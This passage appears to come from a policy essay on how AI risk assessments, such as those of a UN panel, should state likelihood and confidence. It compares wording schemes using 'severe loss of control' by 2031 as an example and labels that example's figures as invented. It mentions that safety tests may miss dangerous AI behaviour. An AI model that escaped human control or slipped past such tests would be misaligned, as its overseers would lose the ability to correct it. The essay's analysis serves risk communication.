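Saeri and colleagues had a similar problem. Their participants were specialists in AI risk who rated only the risks they knew about. People choose to work on a risk partly because it worries them, so these estimates may be higher than a broader group's. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But those forecasters were considering a catastrophe with 800 million deaths instead of one million, so comparing the two sets of estimates does not show how much of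 the difference comes from the choice of experts.

Oweke points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They may know things that outsiders do not, but they also have a stake in some of the conclusions. A rating of "high agreement" among the members would be more convincing if the panel also reported what other specialists thought.

### Comparing one edition with the next

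Both AI groups publish about once a year, and a fixed vocabulary could help readers see what has changed. Suppose one edition describes AI's help for novices as "a growing concern" and the next as "a serious concern". The change could mean that the models have become more helpful, or that new trials have confirmed the modest effect that Hong and colleagues estimated. With two layers, authors would report the first as a larger effect and the second as higher confidence in the same effect. A government might respond to the first with new safeguards, whereas the second would mainly give it less reason to wait for more trials.

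The vocabulary would work this way only if the definitions and the findings stayed the same between editions. If one edition rated the probability of "loss of control" under the UN panel's broad definition and the next used the stricter one, the probability could fall even though the danger had grown.

Speed is a harder problem. The IPCC publishes its reports in cycles of six to seven years, and most of its ratings stay usable for much of that time. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) explain that the UN panel reports every year because AI capabilities can change fundamentally within months. Even annual reports may be too slow for some ratings. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later, by which time companies had released newer models. The experts in the Delphi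 study gave their last answers in November 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026.

Part of the solution is to rate findings about a named generation of models. "Models from mid-2025 gave novices modest help" is as well supported now as when the trial ended. The assumption that it also describes current models goes out of date, and including the date makes that assumption visible. The UN panel can also publish briefs between its annual reports. A rating in a brief might be more current but less carefully checked, since Oweke notes that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny.

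Traceable accounts would be valuable for AI too, because outsiders often cannot tell why one risk is described in stronger terms than another. But Pouget and colleagues observe that companies own much of the important data on advanced AI and guard it closely. Authors who relied on unpublished test results could explain how they reached a rating, though readers could not check the evidence. Even so, an account in which they acknowledged this would be better than the word "likely" alone.

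### Four ways to write the same finding

Severe loss of control is the hardest of the three findings to express, so it is a good test of the alternatives. The wording and the numbers in this table are invented:

| Option | How the finding might read |
|---|---|
| IPCC scheme | "Severe loss of control by the end of 2031 would require AI systems with the capability, propensity and opportunity to undermine human control (limited evidence, low agreement)." |
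| Separate sentences | "Severe loss of control by the end of 2031 is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because no such event has happened and experts disagree about how future systems will behave." |
| Elicited numbers with their spread | "The median estimate among 100 AI researchers was 3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.5 to 15%. The median among 50 general forecasters was 0.3%." |
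| Plain language with evidence gaps | "Experts disagree about whether severe loss of control could happen by the end of 2031. Nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, and safety tests may miss dangerous behaviour." |

The IPCC version is accurate and easy to compare with later editions. It also shows that the evidence is thin and that experts disagree. But it fits a 20% chance and a 0.02% chance equally well, and a minister could easily rank the risk below a lesser one marked "high confidence". The argument for the scheme is that it stops people from mistaking weak evidence for low risk, but nobody has tested whether readers of "limited evidence" avoid that mistake.

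Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as American intelligence agencies do, lets authors give a probability even when the evidence is poor. The reason for the rating comes right after it, and such explanations helped readers in one of Duke's experiments. But people may remember "very unlikely" and forget the rest. Printing the probability as a number could reduce this risk, although the authors would still have to agree on the number.

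The elicited numbers are the most useful for a decision. Suppose a severe loss of control would cost $10 trillion and some safeguard would prevent it entirely. The safeguard would be worth $300 billion at the researchers' median of 3% and $30 billion at the forecasters' 0.3%. A government could therefore buy it for $20 billion without deciding which group to believe. If it cost $200 billion, it would be worth buying only on the researchers' estimate, and the government would have good reason to find out why the two groups differ. The other three versions allow only a rough form of this calculation, or none at all.

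These numbers would be expensive to collect every year, and they could seem more reliable than they are. Authors would have to define the event exactly, say how they chose the experts and publish the full range of answers, and the experts might still all be wrong.

Both AI groups now write in something close to plain language. It is quick, leaves room for reasons, and avoids conflating likelihood with confidence because it uses neither scale. But readers cannot tell how many experts disagree, and next year's authors might use the same words for a different situation.

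An assessment could combine the options. It could use the IPCC's terms for the growth in task length, where there are measurements, and elicited numbers for loss of control, followed by a sentence on why those numbers are so uncertain. Readers would need to know that a number from an expert survey does not have the same support as a "likely" based on measurements, so the assessment would have to give the source of each probability in the same sentence or the next.
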